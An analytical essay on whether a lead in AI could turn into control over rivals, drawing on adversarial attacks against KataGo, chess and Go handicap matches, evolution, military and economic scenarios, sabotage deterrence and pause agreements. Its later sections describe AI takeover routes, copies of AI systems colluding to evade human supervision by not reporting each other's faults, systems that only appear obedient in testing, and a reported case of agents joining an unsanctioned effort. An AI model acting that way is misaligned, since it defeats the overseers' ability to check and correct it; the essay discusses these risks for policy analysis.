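KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, describes the new networks as significantly stronger, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining transformers with KataGo's older design resisted the ring attacker better than the older design alone. But resisting an existing attacker is easier than resisting a new one. We can learn little about KataGo's newest networks from the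 attacks in the table, because Tseng and colleagues ran their tests before those networks were released.

These experiments show that a follower can beat a leader without matching it. This matters most in a direct contest, such as an attack on a computer network. It matters much less in a research race, because knowing KataGo's fault only helps someone design a better Go program by letting them repair that fault. The attacker also needed to practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo, so a leader that kept its best system private and changed it every few weeks would be harder to beat.

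### Cycles in games of skill

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one rival and loses to another.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that many real games have cycles like this, but mostly at middling levels of skill. If height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles, the game looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. They proved that long cycles exist in a broad class of games and found the expected shape in all nine real games they examined.

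Cycles become rarer at high skill levels because one style can beat another only by exploiting its mistakes, and the best players make few.

Suppose three players have the same general skill, but a favourable match of styles is worth 100 points on the Elo scale. Each player wins 64% of its games against one rival and 36% against the other, so none of them can dominate. A fourth player whose general skill is 200 points higher would win 64% of its games against the rival whose style suits it least and 85% against the rival whose style suits it best. The three weaker players can still overtake each other, but each would lose most of its games against the newcomer.

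AI developers may be in a similar position if customers value different strengths. One model might win customers from a second on price, the second from a third on reliability, and the third from the first on difficult work. The changes of lead on Epoch's index aren't evidence of such a cycle, though, because each new leader scored higher on the same scale.

Wang and colleagues argue that their results challenge the claim that cycles become less common at the highest levels of skill, because that claim implies few upsets of this kind in contests involving a program as strong as KataGo. But KataGo can be far better than every human player and still be far from perfect. A perfect player that took each side equally often would win at least half its games against anyone, including an attacker trained specially to beat it. Nobody can tell how close a leader is to that standard just by watching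 it beat weaker opponents.

Some contests have no single best strategy at any level of skill. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever has more soldiers on a field wins it. With six soldiers each and three fields, a 3–3–0 split beats 2–2–2, which beats 4–1–1, which beats 3–3–0. Czarnecki and colleagues don't count variations of Blotto as games of skill, according to *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020).

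In Blotto, a cleverer commander gains no advantage over a rival that randomizes its choices in the right proportions, but having more soldiers can help a great deal. A commander with nine soldiers can put three on each of the three fields and beat any arrangement of six.

### How much material skill can replace

Chess players can measure the opposite trade, in which the more skilful side has fewer resources. They usually value a pawn at one point, a knight or bishop at three, a rook at five and a queen at nine, so each side begins with 39 points, not counting the king. A program gives up about 8% of its material if it starts without a knight, 13% without a rook and 23% without its queen.

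The chess program Leela Chess Zero has special versions for such games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of a match against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, in enough detail to separate his fastest games from the rest.

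| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Result for the human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, the fastest format | Drew the match |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Lost 14–2 |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 4 draws, 6 losses |
| Knight | Liang | Other speeds | 1 win, 3 draws |

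At blitz speed, Leela's skill more than made up for a missing rook against Nakamura. Liang did much better in his other games, though he played only four, and Leela's developers concluded that even strong players need more time to compete. So how much missing material a program can overcome depends partly on how much time its opponent has to think.

A player with extra material usually wants to exchange pieces, because even exchanges increase the relative advantage. If the players have 39 and 34 points, exchanging 25 each leaves 14 and 9, which raises the advantage from 15% to 56%. The chess program Leela avoids this by keeping the position complicated. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that nobody who started a rook ahead won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another chess program. Some players scored 90% to 92% and lost. Leela usually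 reduced its disadvantage gradually until its opponent made a serious mistake, then won through a series of small ones.

The newest challenges involve larger handicaps. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced blitz games in which the program gives up two knights, after an earlier challenge in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Both handicaps leave it six points of material behind, or about 15% of its starting total. For the queen challenge, the organiser offered $300 to the first titled player with a blitz rating over 2,500 to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games.

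In July 2026, the Go AI KataGo played a handicap match against the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo. Shin began with a two-stone advantage, which The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts at about 18.5 points. He also had far more time. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game plus extra time for each move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

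Shin lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning briefly passed 99%, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, both times protecting the advantage he already had. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that left less of the board open, so KataGo had less room to catch up. In the third he concentrated on territory and avoided complicated fights.

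Before the match, some analysts thought a human player might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he had earlier called an even game impossible to win. Park Jung-sang, a professional player who commented on the match, said even three stones would have been hard if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. By Park's account, this spillover from the leader to its followers is large, but it hasn't made them equal.

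In both games, an enormous advantage in skill makes up for only a fairly modest shortage of resources. This supports Christiano's view that a small group with better technology could lose to a much larger world. However, unlike a chess program, which can't use its skill to make new pieces, a leading AI developer can use its technology to earn money and buy more chips. The handicap games are therefore better evidence about a short conflict than about a rivalry that lasts for years.

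### Bacteria that leave room for each other

A leader might also fail to displace its rivals because they do different things from it. In 1998, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano tested how the environment affects this in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium. They grew identical cells in containers of nutrient broth, leaving some still and shaking the others.

In still containers, these bacteria diversify within three to ten days. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes the three main types. The smooth ancestor lives in the broth. A mutant called the wrinkly spreader forms a mat at the surface. Another mutant, the fuzzy spreader, builds rafts at the surface that collapse and sink, so it at first seemed to live at the bottom. This diversity did not evolve in shaken containers, where conditions are the same everywhere, and shaking a population that had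 already diversified destroyed its diversity.

The bacteria help create the different habitats. According to *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters*, early colonists use up oxygen, which creates a gradient between the surface and the deeper broth. A successful first arrival can therefore create conditions that suit a type that could not have thrived before.

Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007), in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, found that a lineage diversified less when other types already occupied the available habitats. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* cites another experiment in which natural communities of microbes left fewer habitats for newcomers, but also one in which competition between closely related strains encouraged them to diversify.

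A varied environment doesn't guarantee diversity either. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports an experiment with 1,000 populations of yeast in which only 10% evolved two stable types, one attached to the container wall and one growing at the bottom.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* shows that slower-growing types can coexist with the fastest-growing one, even without separate places to live. In 1988 he started 12 populations from a single ancestor. His team kept them in shaken flasks with glucose as the main food and moved a small sample of each to fresh broth every day. In 2017 Benjamin Good and colleagues reported that at least nine of the populations had split into lineages that coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. In the best-known case, one type grows faster on glucose, and the other does better on the waste products the first releases.

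These experiments don't test what companies or AI systems would do, but the analogy between bacteria and AI developers suggests looking for trade-offs. The types of bacteria can coexist because a cell that is good at forming a mat is worse at living in the broth. If the same AI system were best and cheapest at every task, a follower would have no separate niche. A leading company, unlike a type of bacterium, can also notice a profitable niche and build a product for it.

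Niches that last may still leave the follower dependent on the leader. The second type of *E. coli* survives on what the first one leaves behind. Similarly, a company that adapts a leader's model for hospitals could do well for years, but it would not be catching up.

### Whether selection will act on AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution will literally apply to AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection needs only variation, some inheritance between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy or keep the versions that perform well.

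He expects this process to favour selfish AI systems, meaning systems that gain influence at the expense of people, whether or not anyone intended it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and gives the example of an AI that helps develop successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. People would have less control over those successors, but a company might use them anyway because they worked better.

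The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that selection by people who plan ahead is more like breeding animals than evolution in the wild. Just as farmers have bred docile cattle, AI developers can select systems for obedience, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

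The disagreement depends on how well developers can tell what they are selecting. A farmer can see that a bull is aggressive, but AI developers might select systems that only appear obedient during testing.

Hendrycks's argument only weakly supports the idea that competition between developers will last, because it assumes that many AI systems already compete. If one developer stopped all the others, selection between developers would end, though variants of its own AI might still compete with each other. If Hendrycks is right, competition could also last a long time without helping the people who hoped it would protect them.

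### Only one round

Games let the weaker side lose and try again, which it may not be able to do elsewhere. The attacker that beat KataGo began with a random network and learned even from games it lost, and those losses used up only computing time. Shin changed his approach after losing his first game to KataGo, which would have won a one-game match.

If there were only one decisive conflict, a follower could not practice against the leader first. It might do best to practice on a stolen or similar system, since Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one. If the attack worked the first time, the leader would have no chance to repair the weakness, and even a very strong leader could lose.

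A leading developer or state could also change the rules before any contest began, by keeping its system private, buying up scarce chips or blocking a rival's supplies. KataGo can't do the equivalent to Shin, such as refusing to play, taking back his two stones or cutting off his access to the programs he trains with.

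## What would turn a lead into control over everyone else

A leader that can keep its best system private or cut off a rival's supplies does not yet control anyone. It still has to turn its research into weapons, production or influence, get far enough before rivals react, defeat their response, and then keep its position. If it had a 70% chance of completing each of these four steps after completing the earlier ones, its chance of completing all four would be 24%. But the steps may be linked, because an AI that invents excellent weapons may also be good at hiding them and at predicting what rivals will do.

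### Turning research into weapons

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in AI could turn into control through military power. He imagines billions of automated scientists making decades of progress in military technology within a few years, and uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

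Whether a lead would bring control over everyone else depends on the size of the speed-up. If military research ran at ten times its old pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of old research, the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range. A lead of six to nine months, roughly what separates American and Chinese models now, would equal five to seven and a half years. China fielded its stealth fighter 12 years after the United States fielded the F-22, and the United States could not dictate to China in the meantime. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires a longer lead or a bigger speed-up, and he expects that a lead of months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

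The 1991 coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, so slow progress in robotics would hold the leader back.

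Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories and the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. If one economy grows 30% a year and a rival grows 3%, the ratio of their sizes increases tenfold in a decade, but only 59% in the first two years. Rivals would therefore have time to react to a lead based on mass production alone.

Hacking needs no factories, and Aschenbrenner suggests that it could shut down the armed forces of a country that lacks superintelligence. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, even states with strong cyber forces have so far carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in wartime. A much better attacker might do more damage, though its targets would be using AI to find and fix their weaknesses.

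A leader might also win by planning better. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI describe traps that look attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead. If a plan for moving supplies goes wrong only at the eighth decision, a system that can reliably look seven decisions ahead will adopt it, while one that can look eight ahead will avoid it. A small gap in ability could then suddenly matter a great deal. The gap would matter less in a war so confused that nobody could reliably plan even three decisions ahead.

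### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The country leading in AI might not need to fight to gain control over the others. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether it could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He sets aside the possibility that others would use force to stop it.

His argument starts from growth that feeds on itself. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output. Davidson uses an equation in which a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, like the r = 2 case in the growth models. Suppose one group of countries produces 60% of the world's output and grows at 10% a year to begin with, while everyone else produces 40% and starts at 6.7%:

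| Year | Larger group's output | Everyone else's output | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest alone, and he thinks an AI boom could get it there. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

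Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. A government might accept that loss in exchange for permanent dominance.

Davidson finds spillovers a stronger objection. Suppose American companies have the best AI and German companies have factories and skilled workers. The Americans will compete to sell advice, and the Germans will use it to build better robots in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after such a breakthrough to happen abroad. To keep the technology at home, the US government would have to ban sales that American companies badly wanted to make.

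Davidson tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power at home might also do it. American policy partly conflicts with such an effort, since the Trump administration says in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) that it wants to establish global dominance through technology exports. Exports can make customers dependent on the leader, but they also let those customers study the technology.

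Members of a dominant bloc would also have reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single country could use its laws to prevent such a split.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

Rivals can respond only to what they know about. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI could make discoveries inside a small data centre, where outsiders would have almost no way of seeing them. Governments have hidden discoveries before. British intelligence worked out public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before academics described it.

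A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AI does the research, because human employees would know nothing worth leaking and human spies couldn't join a company staffed by machines. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

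Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that no government can be sure what its rivals know. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before Americans discovered it in 2023. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching the next levels would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner shares this worry and expects that, without much better security, China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

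So the commenter's argument applies only after a leader has secured its computers, and it applies better to research than to production. A government that can hide a new drone design on a server would still struggle to hide the factories needed to build a million drones.

### Nuclear weapons, allies and supplies

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear weapons, which give a weaker country a way to punish a stronger one. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles.

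Stopping 99% of 300 nuclear warheads would still let three through, and those could destroy three cities. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping them all is 13%. At 99.9% per warhead it rises to 82%, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one gets through. These figures assume that each failure is independent, but a single mistake about where the rival's submarines are could let dozens through. The leader also could not rehearse the attack against the real enemy. Drexler argues that systems that do well in controlled tests often fail badly against an opponent, and that military history is full of weapons that performed unpredictably in war.

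The threat could still weaken over time. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. A country that feared for its submarines could build more weapons, move them more often or prepare to launch sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about the last option because it leaves less time to discover that a warning was false.

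Nuclear retaliation is also a poor response to a leader that never attacks. If a country fell behind by a few per cent of world output each year, the loss in any single year would be too small to justify a nuclear war.

Coalitions suit that kind of contest better, as Davidson's trading blocs show. The leader can build a coalition too. Mateusz quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei that democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Each country that accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse. The Spaniards in Mexico gained from a similar approach, offering local peoples a better position than the Aztecs did.

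Rivals could also deny the leader something it needs. Advanced chips are made in steps spread across several countries, so a leader cut off by a key supplier might have to rebuild part of the industry. This threat is weaker if the suppliers are the leader's allies, and it may fade as technology improves. Pruet and colleagues give the example of Germany, which needed imported saltpetre for explosives until its chemists found a way to do without it. Researchers are already using AI to look for substitutes for rare earth elements.

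### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say it may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks on AI facilities.

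As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that tried to build superintelligence would first face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres. If every major power expected this, none would try to build it. Sabotage would also cost a rival less than trying to win the race.

They see three main weaknesses in the plan. A well-defended project might become immune to hacking, perhaps because its own AI repairs its security flaws, which would leave missiles as the only threat. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there. Deterrence would also fail if one side doubted that the other took superintelligence seriously enough to attack.

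They also expect MAIM to delay AI rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the need for large, visible data centres. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, which a state could hide in an ordinary office building.

### Why a rival might attack early

A country that expects to lose has a reason to act while it still can. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it can live with being behind. If AI might suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, an attack may look less risky than waiting.

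Suppose the weaker side counts domination as a loss of 100, and an attack on the leader's data centres, with the retaliation that follows, as a loss of 30. If the attack were certain to work, it would be the better choice once the chance of domination passed 30%. If it had only a 50% chance of working, the chance of domination would have to pass 60%. But if being behind meant a loss of only 20, attacking would not be worth it even if it were certain to work.

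The weaker side's response depends on what it believes, which may be wrong. Drexler warns that a country which "rightly or wrongly" thought it was losing might consider even nuclear options. It might set off a nuclear explosion offshore, high above the atmosphere, which would destroy unprotected electronics for hundreds of kilometres without directly hurting people. It might gamble that the other side would respond in the same way instead of destroying the attacker's cities. Drexler concludes that gaining confidence in victory could itself be dangerous.

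Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to get clearly ahead and then offer its rivals a deal. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he suggests promising not to interfere in their affairs and sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on its spread. He hopes this would prevent last-ditch sabotage. But Drexler most fears the moment when everyone can see who will win. The losing side would have to trust a promise it would soon be unable to enforce.

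Leaders might also have too little time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

### Keeping control afterwards

A victorious leader would have to stop everyone else from building similar AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator could do this at home with robot police that never disobey, constant surveillance and near-perfect lie detectors. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who could turn against them, and AI might remove that weakness.

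As training became cheaper, the leader would have to monitor ever smaller computers abroad, and a single rival that escaped notice could start again. The same problem makes MAIM temporary. Davidson suggests that a dominant country could protect its position by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. He doubts that a country could become dominant this way, unless a modest advantage were enough to claim nearly all of those resources.

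Many leads would not result in domination. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war against China and its partners only with heavy losses, or one that could bargain from strength but would still have to compromise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether any single advance would be decisive. If AI improved through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but be unable to defeat one at level 29.

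The leader might also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a person, company or state has a decisive strategic advantage only while it stays in charge. The rapid self-improvement that could create a huge lead would also leave less time to check each new system, so the leader could lose control of the AI that gave it the advantage.

### When the leader is an AI system

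An AI acting for itself would start without territory, factories or an army. But it could run many copies of itself, which might earn money, persuade people, break into computers or offer governments their services. People might also hand it power without a struggle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition could lead companies and states to leave more and more decisions to AI until people could no longer take those decisions back, even if each system followed its instructions.

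Threatening retaliation would work poorly against such a system, because it has no cities to lose. It would still need chips and electricity, so people could try to shut it down. That would be fairly easy if it ran in one data centre. If it ran in hundreds of data centres across 20 countries, governments would have to act together, and they might have to switch off computers that their hospitals, banks and armies relied on.

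Much then depends on whether the copies would act together. Two copies of a model begin with the same parameters, so each can predict the other unusually well and may trust it more than an unfamiliar system. They have good reason to cooperate if both aim for the same outcome in the world, such as a cure for a disease. But if each aims to increase its own score or its own user's profits, they become rivals despite being identical, just as two equally selfish people can fight over the same house. Different instructions and experiences would also make the copies less alike.

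In August 2026 METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one unsanctioned effort, so AI agents can organise on a large scale without permission. But about 500 did not join, and agents can work together on one task without sharing a lasting goal.

An AI that builds a more capable successor has to make sure the successor will pursue the same goals, just as human developers do with the AI they build. If it couldn't, it might refuse to build a successor, or it might build one that pushed it aside. Either outcome could slow a takeover by one AI, but the second would put another AI in charge.

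Several powerful AI systems might restrain each other, as rival states sometimes do. This would protect people only if at least one of the systems had the goal of protecting them or needed something from them. Systems with different goals could agree that human supervision hindered them and help each other avoid it, for example by not reporting faults when asked to check each other's work. They could then divide whatever they gained.

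AI systems could also harm people without colluding. Two rival mining companies may poison the same river without wishing any harm to the people downstream. AI systems that competed for energy and land could cause similar harm on a larger scale, and selection might favour those that left the least for people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a related worry about MAIM, that a state relying on AI to hold back its enemies would want a system that was good at gaining power over people.

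### Whether rivals could slow down together

These dangers give rivals a reason to agree to slow down. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to do so would be extremely unstable, because either side could abandon it and reach superintelligence first. Drexler is more hopeful, and proposes inspections that confirm the limits on a weapon without revealing how it works, followed by a shift towards defensive weapons that make everyone harder to attack.

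Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice as a simple game. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and only their order matters:

| This country's choice | Usual view, rival holds back | Usual view, rival races | Revised view, rival holds back | Revised view, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

On the usual view, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign racing a lower value because it increases the risk of catastrophe and may not lead to domination. With these numbers, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a rival much less likely to race.

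In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a version in which two companies can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. This risk can grow as the gap widens.

Suppose racing together would raise each company's profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety would raise them by 6%. Both would do better by keeping pace if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 4% a year. They may still race, since each might gain by speeding up alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither company can gain by changing only its own plan. They find that both companies race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria,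 so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

Restraint in this model also lets the follower challenge the lead. The leader stops once it is a certain distance ahead of safety, and waits until either safety or the follower catches up. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide new capabilities for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model leaves out harm to the public, and restraint would be easier if the companies cared about that too.

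Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. The follower gets ahead partly through its own research and partly through spillovers, which fade as it approaches a leader that has stopped. With constant research speeds, this gives:

time to catch up / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from spillovers divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A follower that relies on copying needs longer to catch up than its lag suggests. If the two sources contribute equally, catching up takes 1.4 times the lag. If spillovers contribute four times as much as the follower's own research, it takes twice the lag. In Gan's main example, which also lets research accelerate, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from spillovers and it needs 12 months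 to catch up.

Even if both countries agree to pause, the follower might secretly continue. In Gan's example, a country values the agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. Inspectors would need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating worth no more than keeping the agreement.

The inspectors' task gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that began cheating at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that began two years later would need only 5.7, so inspectors would have to work faster to have the same chance of catching it. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, this limit would rise to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would raise it to 31.8 months. The AI Futures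 Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

Gan describes these figures as illustrations. They use assumed values for each country, and they assume that there are always 12 months in which a cheating leader could be caught and that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. If only that final goal mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating.

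### What experts expect

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and experts on the economics of AI for their paper, which OpenAI published in February 2026. None of the interviewees was confident they could predict the outcome. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, described decision-makers caught between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

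Some of those quoted commented on whether power would become concentrated. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said that whoever went quiet and used AI to deliver fusion power or a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world". Neil Thompson, who worked on the "meek models" papers, described innovations appearing in new places around the world and changing the balance of power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorbed it, which would help a follower with better-organised forces. These comments show a range of opinion, but not how many experts hold each view.

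Amadori and colleagues collected experts' public statements and found three groups. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate, and the second expects humanity to lose control. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without letting one country or company prevail over all the others. Members of this third group disagree about jobs and wealth, and some fear that economic power will become extremely concentrated. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the three positions.
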